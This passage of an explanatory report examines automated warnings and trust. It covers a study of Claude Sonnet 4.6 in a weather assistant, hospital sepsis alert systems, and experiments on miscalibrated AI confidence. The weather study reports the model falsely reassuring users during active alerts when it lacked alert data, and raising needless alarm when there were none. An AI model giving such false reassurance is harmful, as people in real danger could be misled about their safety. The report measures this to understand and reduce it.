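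To find out how often this happens, he recorded real alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model behind Stormwise. He used 69 cases with an active alert, 32 from US locations without one, and 16 from outside the United States, where the service issues no alerts. The model answered each case under five conditions, which varied its instructions and whether it received the alerts.

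Fadurudeen counted an answer as false reassurance if it stated, during an active alert, that there was no alert or no hazard. He did not count answers that merely played down the danger or answers stating that the model could not see alerts. For cases without an alert, he counted how often the model rated the danger above "none".

| Condition | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm when there was no alert |
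|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with Stormwise's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, with neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, with neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit this | 31 of 69 (45%) | 32 of 32 |
| A plain question with no instructions | 0 of 69 | Not scored |

In the last row, the model only asked what the user was preparing for, so the zero is not evidence that it performed well. In the other conditions without alerts, every false reassurance was implicit. The model described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, whereas in Tucson it had said outright that there was no alert.

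Telling the model to say that it had no access to alerts did not help. It did so in only 12 of 69 answers, and the rise from 38% to 45% could be due to chance. The model received no error message when the alerts were missing, so its input was the same whether there were no alerts or nobody had checked for them. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants keep "no alert found" separate from "alerts not checked" and tell the user which applies.

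Giving the model access to alerts removed the false reassurance but not the false alarms. With neutral instructions, it still reported some danger in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, although it rated the danger as minor in 27 of those. The number of false alarms fell from 28 to 10 when one added sentence told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency.

Stormwise's count of zero falsely reassuring answers deserves some caution, because Fadurudeen labelled the answers himself and had entered Stormwise in a competition with prize money. His first round of labelling found false reassurance in 6 of its 66 answers, and the figure fell to zero after he wrote more detailed categories. But the large difference between having alerts and not having them does not depend on that change. If answers that played down the danger also count, Stormwise's total is 3 of 66, compared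 with 33 of 69 for the model with neutral instructions and no alerts.

The results cover one model and few of the most dangerous situations. Fadurudeen's computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, and the cases included essentially no tornadoes. The study shows that a model without alerts can give calm advice during a real hazard. It had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether anyone would stay out of a shelter because of that advice. Someone whose phone has just sounded an official alert may ignore the chatbot, or may ask it because they hope the alert is wrong.

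### Trust in alerts written by AI

Officials have also begun to use AI to write to the public. In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds. The graphic was wrong, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026). Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk to his county. Most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use such tools, but Myers and most other experts believe many staff already do. The appeal is understandable, because officials often write alerts in jargon and leave out information the public needs.

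Readers may not be suspicious enough to catch the errors. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reports that people in one research project often found AI-generated emergency messages more credible than human-written ones. Junfeng Jiao, a team member, thinks some people see technology as neutral and expect it to give accurate answers. He also points to age, citing a company report in which about 40% of millennials and Gen Z said they trust AI more than humans in most cases.

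A credible alert is useful only if it is correct. Clearer wording could lead more people to act on a correct warning, but it could also make a mistaken one more persuasive. Myers said the Alabama manager's graphic "did what he wanted it to do".

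## Hospital sepsis alerts: three systems and what clinicians did with them

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and often with intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, while *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) puts the rise at about 8%.

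The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and confusion, are also common in hospital patients who do not have it, so busy staff can easily miss it. Many hospitals therefore use automatic alerts. Unlike a family under a tornado warning, a doctor or nurse who receives an alert can check the danger themselves, by examining the patient, before deciding what to do.

### From patient record to alert

The best-known system is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic, supplies the electronic patient records used by more than half of US hospitals. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses the latest entries in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert appears on a clinician's screen, and the clinician decides whether to order tests or start treatment. The usual tests are a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a measurement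 of lactate, which rises when organs are short of oxygen.

Although the score looks like a percentage, Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a committee set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A doctor there who saw a 6 could not tell from the number alone how likely sepsis was.

### The Epic model at Michigan

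Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The probability that the model scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

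Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, about one for every eight patients flagged, and missed 1,709. (The paper first reported one in 15, and *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected this to one in eight.) The chance of sepsis was about 7% overall and 12% after an alert. Without an alert it was still about 5%, or one in 18, so a nurse could not safely assume the patient was well.

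Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, so those alerts were of little use. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, and staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one. That could still be worthwhile if a check takes two minutes and earlier treatment saves a life, but the checks also take staff away from other patients.

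Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Michigan's result was not unusual, however. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, found an average of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model in outside tests published up to August 2025.

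### A score that echoes the doctor

A high score is of little use if it appears only after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's success came that late. They examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off times and compared the results:

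| Scores counted | Discrimination | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any of the tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors placed the first order, the model did no better than guessing. Of the patients it flagged at that stage, 5% developed sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed an order before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

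Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model's predictions relied partly on the doctors' behaviour. Antibiotics were among its inputs, and a doctor who prescribes them often already suspects an infection. Researchers call it label leakage when the input data contains hints of the outcome being predicted.

But the Epic model also had less data early in a stay. To separate the two explanations, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, without doctors' orders. Its discrimination fell from 0.60 before the patient met the sepsis definition to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model's drop was more than half as large as the Epic model's, so that share probably reflects how hard sepsis is to predict early, and leakage may explain the rest.

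Leakage matters because it can give a doctor false confirmation. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Once in the record, the orders raise the score and trigger an alert. The Michigan figures imply that, over a whole stay, an alert was about 3.7 times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without. If she treats the alert as new evidence, her estimate rises to about 62%. But if the alert only reflects her own orders, her estimate should stay at 30%, because raising it would count her suspicion twice. The higher estimate may lead her to stop looking for another cause, such as a blood clot in the lungs.

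The reverse error is also possible. A doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no tests, the score stays low, and the absence of an alert seems to support her view. Kamran and colleagues studied only the scores, so their results cannot show how often either error happens. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still be useful if it prompts a nurse who hasn't spoken to the doctor to watch the patient more closely.

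### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, built from a series of small decision trees and trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that it addresses earlier concerns about the method. It may still reflect some of the doctors' suspicions, because its inputs include the medicines a patient has received, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

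The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When the model detected a case, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

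This is a large improvement, although the test was somewhat favourable to the model. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 counts as signs of infection. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alert should help those patients most. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who met the definition in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

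The mix of patients also inflates the model's measured discrimination. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, and found a discrimination of 0.89 over 198,494 visits. But in 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and someone with a sprained ankle is easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Discrimination was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder. It was also 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

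In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's measured performance depends on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. Most studies use each patient's highest score, so a patient who triggers ten false alerts counts as one error, even though clinicians have to deal with all ten. Evaluated per patient, the standard version of the model, without local training, had a discrimination of 0.86 across 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The researchers then tested how well the model, at each hour of the stay, separated patients still in hospital who developed sepsis within the next eight hours from those who did not. Average discrimination fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

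Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, discrimination fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alert mutes the later one that would have come just before sepsis began. A nurse in such a hospital might reasonably find the absence of an alert reassuring, even though the system is muted.

Scores from the per-prediction tests vary widely. Wong and colleagues found scores of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon in 2026, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours, both with locally trained models. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour, which probably means that predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, doesn't raise a model's score.

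Local training makes scores hard to compare between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. None of these three studies tested whether the new version saved lives.

### TREWS: prompt confirmation and survival

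In 2015, researchers at Johns Hopkins University began developing another machine-learning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). They published three studies of it in 2022, covering two years of use at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C., area. The senior author, Suchi Saria, founded and runs Bayesian Health, the company that developed TREWS further, so she has a financial interest in the results.

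According to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, TREWS puts a note in the corner of the patient's record with a list of reasons for concern, and the clinician can disagree. The note does not block the screen. The developers had listened to clinicians' complaints about early alerts, and *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that the version in use waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting. This should reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

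TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. TREWS also caught 82% of the sepsis cases that researchers identified afterwards. These figures are much better than the old Epic model's. The comparison is rough, though, because TREWS alerted only after clearer signs appeared, and the clinicians who confirmed sepsis had already seen the alert.

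To measure the benefit, the researchers compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and what symptoms they had. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that patients in the first group had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner. Their death rate was 18% lower.

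This comparison doesn't support the headline that TREWS cut deaths by nearly 20%. All the patients had an alert, so the comparison estimates the effect of answering an alert quickly, not the effect of installing the system. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm and may have confirmed the most obvious cases first. A well-staffed ward may also both answer alerts faster and provide better care.

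An invented example shows that such differences could produce the whole result. Suppose that answering an alert makes no difference to survival. There are 1,000 clear cases of sepsis, of which 10% die, and 1,000 unclear ones, of which 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 65% of the clear cases and 35% of the unclear ones:

| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Total deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
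| Confirmed promptly | 650, with 65 deaths | 350, with 70 deaths | 135 |
| Not confirmed promptly | 350, with 35 deaths | 650, with 130 deaths | 165 |

The death rate could be 18% lower among promptly confirmed patients even if the alerts saved nobody. The researchers' adjustments would remove this difference if the records showed which cases were clear. They could not fully remove it if clinicians recognized clear cases by how the patient looked, or if the difference came from the number of nurses on duty. If clinicians instead confirmed the sickest patients first, the true benefit might be larger than 18%.

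A randomised comparison avoids the problem because clinicians do not choose which patients are in each group. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of emergency patients to a machine-learning alert or ordinary care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, and about 60% did without it. This is better evidence that a learned alert speeds up treatment, though faster antibiotics do not guarantee fewer deaths.

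### SCREEN: a simple alert in a randomised trial

The largest randomised test of these alerts used no machine learning. The SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in JAMA in 2025, covered 60,055 admissions to 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The computer raised an alert when a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Critical Care Reviews has a detailed account of the trial.

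The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All the wards began with the alert running silently, then groups of wards switched to visible alerts at intervals, in random order, until every ward had them. This design suits hospitals that intend to introduce a system everywhere, but the visible alerts come mostly in the later months, when other things may have changed.

The SCREEN trial ran through the Covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of the patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those on wards without them. The raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjusting for the period and the ward, the researchers found a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

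The two results can both be correct. Suppose that the alert reduces deaths by 15% throughout, but patients become sicker over time:

| | Silent alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 8,000 patients, 240 deaths (3.0%) | 2,000 patients, 51 deaths (2.55%) |
| Late months | 2,000 patients, 80 deaths (4.0%) | 8,000 patients, 272 deaths (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 10,000 patients, 320 deaths (3.2%) | 10,000 patients, 323 deaths (3.2%) |

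Comparing patients within each period shows a benefit that does not appear in the totals. But the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model describes the changes over time. If the model overestimates how much sicker the later patients were, it will also overestimate how many lives the alert saved.

The changes in treatment give some reason to doubt the 15% reduction in deaths, which would mean roughly 165 fewer among the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts. The alert went off for 4,299 of these patients. Compared with similar patients on the other wards, about 8 percentage points more of them had fluids within 12 hours (some 330 extra patients), and 9 points more started new antibiotics at some time during their stay (some 370). It would be surprising if treating so few more people prevented 165 deaths, unless much of the benefit came from treating others sooner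 or watching them more closely. These differences in treatment are unadjusted, so the calculation is only a rough check.

There were also signs of harm. Wards with visible alerts had more emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped, more patients who newly needed dialysis, and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can flourish after antibiotics. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. Some of these differences may also be due to the pandemic.

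SCREEN's alert gave staff no information beyond what they had already measured and recorded. If it saved lives, it probably did so by prompting someone to look at the measurements together and act on them. A more accurate model might do better, but SCREEN cannot show that. Good discrimination in a test also does not guarantee that staff will treat the right patients sooner.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems. The size of the effect may depend as much on how staff respond to an alert as on how the system triggers it.

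### What clinicians do with the alerts

Clinicians acknowledged alerts at very different rates. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of patients with a visible alert, and doctors for 72%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an acknowledgement rate of 13% for Epic's alerts at one large health system in 2023, and attributes it to workload and alert fatigue as well as the model's failings.

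In hospitals, the cry-wolf effect is called alert fatigue. A low acknowledgement rate does not prove alert fatigue, since a nurse who is already at the bedside may ignore the message on the screen. Acknowledging an alert also does not mean that anyone acted on it. In SCREEN, only 14% of the patients with a visible alert had a lactate test within 12 hours.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports a March 2022 survey of trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital. The hospital's rule-based alert popped up whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 trainees who knew about the alert, 62.5% complained of excessive alerts and fatigue, and 77.5% found it unhelpful. Nearly half did not know how to suppress it, and a third said nurses also contacted them about the alerts.

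Among the 67 who criticised the alert or the treatment tool that came with it, 75% said it went off for patients who did not have sepsis. 69% said the patient was already receiving treatment, so they evidently recognised that the alert was redundant. This is some evidence against the worry about false confirmation, although people may notice the annoyance more readily than any effect on their judgement. Only 92 of the 673 trainees invited took part, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

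Researchers cannot tell from an overall override rate whether clinicians also dismiss the alerts that would have helped. They would have to record separately how often clinicians followed correct alerts and how often they followed wrong ones.

By a rough estimate, which assumes that each alert concerned a different patient, clinicians confirmed about 10,700 TREWS alerts. Only about 8,000 of the patients TREWS flagged met the definition of sepsis that the researchers applied afterwards. Clinicians must then have confirmed at least 2,600 alerts for patients who did not meet it, or about 11% of all alerts for such patients. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that the definition missed, and clinicians may have agreed with the system too readily about others. Either way, clinicians left many false alerts unconfirmed, so they were not following TREWS blindly.

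### When clinicians would have treated

A clinician can also rely too much on an alert by waiting for it before starting treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

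Many models learn to predict when a patient will meet that definition. An alert two hours before that point would count as an early success in a validation study, but it would come five hours after the clinicians in the survey would have started treatment. A doctor who waited because the model had not yet given an alert would be worse off than one with no alert system.

This seems to conflict with the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, in which the alerts that caught sepsis typically came before doctors had ordered anything. The difference may be that someone reading a description of a single patient has time to concentrate and probably suspects that something is wrong, while a doctor on a ward has many patients and may reach this one late. An alert that comes too late to help an attentive doctor could therefore still help an overworked one. The seven-hour average comes from only eight cases,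 so it may not apply to sepsis in general.

### An alert that became an order

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described how an alert can put pressure on someone who has better information. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as hospital protocol required.

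Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the extra fluid would end up in her lungs. When he objected, the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who had overheard them prescribed dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The article does not report the diagnosis, so the alert may well have been right about sepsis. The problem was treating a warning about sepsis as an order to give fluids. An alert with a 12% chance of being right can justify a quick examination, but giving fluids to a patient who may not be able to clear them needs much better grounds. The charge nurse followed the protocol without allowing for the catheter, which was a reason for caution whether or not the woman had sepsis.

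The story comes from Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. Like the duty officers who saw missiles on the screen in 1980, Hart had a separate source of evidence that he knew how to read. He did not have the authority to change the treatment, and the patient avoided the fluids because Hart refused an instruction and a doctor happened to be within earshot.

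## Experiments in which the AI's stated confidence is wrong

Researchers cannot ethically give doctors false sepsis scores to see how they respond, so most of the evidence on misstated probabilities comes from experiments in which little is at stake.

In many of these experiments, a person answers a question alone, sees an AI's answer and stated confidence, and then keeps or changes their first answer. Experimenters often script the AI's answers instead of using a real AI, so they can hold its accuracy fixed while making its stated confidence too high, too low or accurate. "Confidence" here usually means the chance that the AI's answer is right, not the chance of a dangerous event.

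### City photographs

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got about 65% right without help. The AI got 70% right in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one third of the participants, 70% in another third and 80% in the rest. Each person judged ten practice photographs, filled in a questionnaire and then judged 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

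Few participants noticed when the AI's confidence was wrong. The questionnaire asked whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing. They had little evidence, because they could check the AI only against their own opinion of each photograph. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

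People with the overconfident AI switched to its answer 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated AI and 40% for the underconfident one. These rates apparently count only the photographs on which people had first disagreed with the AI. Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. If all three groups started at 65%, the group with the calibrated AI finished at about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%, and the other two finished at about 72%.

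The participants used the confidence figures fairly sensibly. Someone who is right 65% of the time has some reason to overrule an AI that seems to be right 60% of the time, but much less if it seems to be right 80% of the time.

In this experiment, however, "calibrated" meant only that the AI's average confidence matched its overall accuracy. Li and colleagues let its stated confidence vary by up to 15 points either way between photographs, so an AI could count as calibrated while being more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The experiment therefore tested only one kind of miscalibration, in which all the figures are too high or too low.

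### Why telling people did not help

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and the AI's overall score at the end of the practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their final answers were hardly more accurate:

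| AI's average confidence | Switched to its answer, not told | Switched to its answer, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew that their AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. The best response would have been to subtract ten points from each confidence figure and keep using the AI, which was still right more often than they were. Instead, they trusted its predictions less (an average of 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment), although the predictions were no less accurate.

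More surprisingly, trust also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, among people who had just heard that their AI was more accurate than its confidence suggested. Li and colleagues think people apply social rules to computers, so overconfidence comes across as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The wording of the message may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. A participant who took 20 points off a stated 80% would get 60%. That is below the average person's own accuracy, so the participant could reasonably ignore the AI. The practice round was too short to correct that impression, since even a calibrated AI with 80% confidence would get seven or fewer of ten photographs right about a third of the time.

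But this explanation doesn't fit the underconfident AI. The example in that message implied adding 20 points, which would turn 60% into 80%, yet people switched to its answers only 45% of the time. A general loss of trust better explains that group's behavior.

The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than comparisons within each experiment, because Li and colleagues recruited participants separately for each one. The second experiment also combined a message with feedback, so it is unclear which of the two lowered trust.

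### Logic puzzles with misleading labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of such puzzles alone. The scripted AI was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low.

In eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. In seven others, the label was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had a medium label.

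People who had solved a puzzle correctly were more likely to switch to the AI's wrong answer if it was labeled high-confidence. When the AI's answer was right but labeled low-confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched.

The gap between 20 points and 2 overstates the harm from a miscalibrated system, because Fregosi and colleagues call each single answer calibrated or miscalibrated. Under the usual definition, a calibrated AI that gives 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. This experiment would count each of those errors as miscalibrated, even though the AI is calibrated. The gap is a better measure of how strongly people follow the confidence label. In a real system, better calibration would make misleading labels less common but could not eliminate them.

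Fregosi and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the misleading labels. They suggest that participants sensed them, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the label was not misleading (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But ratings differed much more between high-confidence labels (2.48) and low-confidence labels (1.87). Everyone also did the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of every result.

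### Is accurate calibration enough?

Accurate stated confidence should help if people follow it, but they may give it too much or too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that making an AI look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy. One possible reason is that people give the AI's evidence too little weight, as the radiologists who read X-rays with an AI did. Exaggerating the evidence could then bring its influence closer to the right level. But the exaggeration does harm when the AI is wrong or when people already give it enough weight.

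Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried a more systematic adjustment based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

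w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and lower values mean more distortion. Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. They then approximately reversed the formula, so that the probability on the screen would feel like the true one:

| Calibrated probability | How it feels, by the formula | What the corrected display shows |
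|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |

The study used two tasks, both with American online workers. In the first, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise the rating. After each case, participants in both tasks saw what had happened and rated their trust in the system.

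Four groups saw a neural network's raw or calibrated probabilities, with or without the correction. A fifth group saw corrected probabilities followed by random outcomes. Trust did not differ significantly between the first four groups. But participants' ratings correlated most strongly with the model's predictions when its probabilities were both calibrated and corrected. Calibration alone made almost no difference to this correlation.

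That last result is weak evidence against calibration, because the network's raw probabilities needed little correction. They were off by an average of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. With only 30 or 35 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed the effect of such a small change.

### Why following more closely is not deciding better

Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings followed the model, but did not test whether their decisions were better. In the loan task, ratings could follow the model closely without being the best decisions, because of how they were paid. An approval rated 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents otherwise, while a 4 earned or lost 5 cents. Rejections rated 1 and 2 earned the same amounts if the borrower did not repay and lost them otherwise, and a 3 earned nothing. If a borrower had a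 60% chance of repaying, a 5 earned 2 cents on average and a 4 earned 1 cent. The best policy was therefore to choose 5 when the chance of repayment was above 50% and 1 when it was below.

If the predictions are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a participant who follows that policy has a correlation of 0.87 with the model. Someone whose ratings rise smoothly with the prediction has a correlation closer to 1 but earns less money. The correlation falls further below 1 at the low thresholds that suit many warnings. A forecaster who correctly warns whenever the probability is above 5%, and never below it, has a correlation of 0.38.

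The correction could also mislead a professional who takes probabilities at face value. Suppose a warning is worth issuing when the probability exceeds 5%, and the calibrated probability is 8%. The corrected display would show about 3%, so a forecaster who applied the 5% threshold would not issue the warning. To issue it, she would have to know about the correction and lower her threshold to match, which defeats the correction's purpose.

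The right correction also depends on the task. With γ = 0.71, the formula predicts that 30% feels like 33%, so a correction based on it would have removed only a small part of the 18-point overestimate in the tornado experiment by Gulacsik and colleagues.

### When a calibrated model is hard to follow

Calibration can also be insufficient because the person has information that the model lacks. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even with a perfectly calibrated model, the best policy can require a person to trust some lower-confidence predictions more than higher-confidence ones.

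An invented example shows the problem. A model gives 100 storms a 10% chance of a tornado and another 100 a 20% chance. The forecaster judges each storm weak or strong before she sees the model's figure:

| Forecaster's judgement | Model gives 10% | Model gives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 storms, 2 tornadoes (2.5%) | 20 storms, 2 tornadoes (10%) |
| Strong | 20 storms, 8 tornadoes (40%) | 80 storms, 18 tornadoes (22.5%) |

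The model is calibrated, because the 10 and 20 tornadoes that follow match its probabilities of 10% and 20%. The forecaster's judgement is also useful, since 26% of the storms she judges strong produce tornadoes, compared with 4% of those she judges weak. But among the storms she judges strong, those the model puts at 10% produce tornadoes more often than those it puts at 20%. This could happen if the 20% already accounts for the radar rotation that impressed her, while she usually judges a 10% storm strong because of a spotter's report that the model doesn't use.

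Suppose she has to decide whether to evacuate an outdoor concert, which is worthwhile only if the actual probability is above 30%. She should evacuate for a strong storm when the AI's stated probability is 10%, but not when it is 20%. Few people would discover that rule or feel comfortable following it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act because the model's confidence, or her own, rose. They show that in infinitely many situations like this one, no such policy is the best available. Calling the assumption "rational" is questionable, since a forecaster who knew the table would be right to violate it. The assumption works better as a description of how people normally use a probability.

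The reversal matters only when the warning threshold lies between the two probabilities that are in the wrong order. It does not matter at a threshold of 5%, where the forecaster should act on every storm except the weak ones that the AI puts at 10%, which is a natural policy.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model aligned with its user if the true chance of the event never falls when the model's confidence and the user's confidence each rise or stay the same. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the software would record the forecaster's judgement first, then show either 40% or 22.5% for a strong storm, depending on that judgement. This method would need a lot of data. If the 40% is based on only 20 storms, it has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

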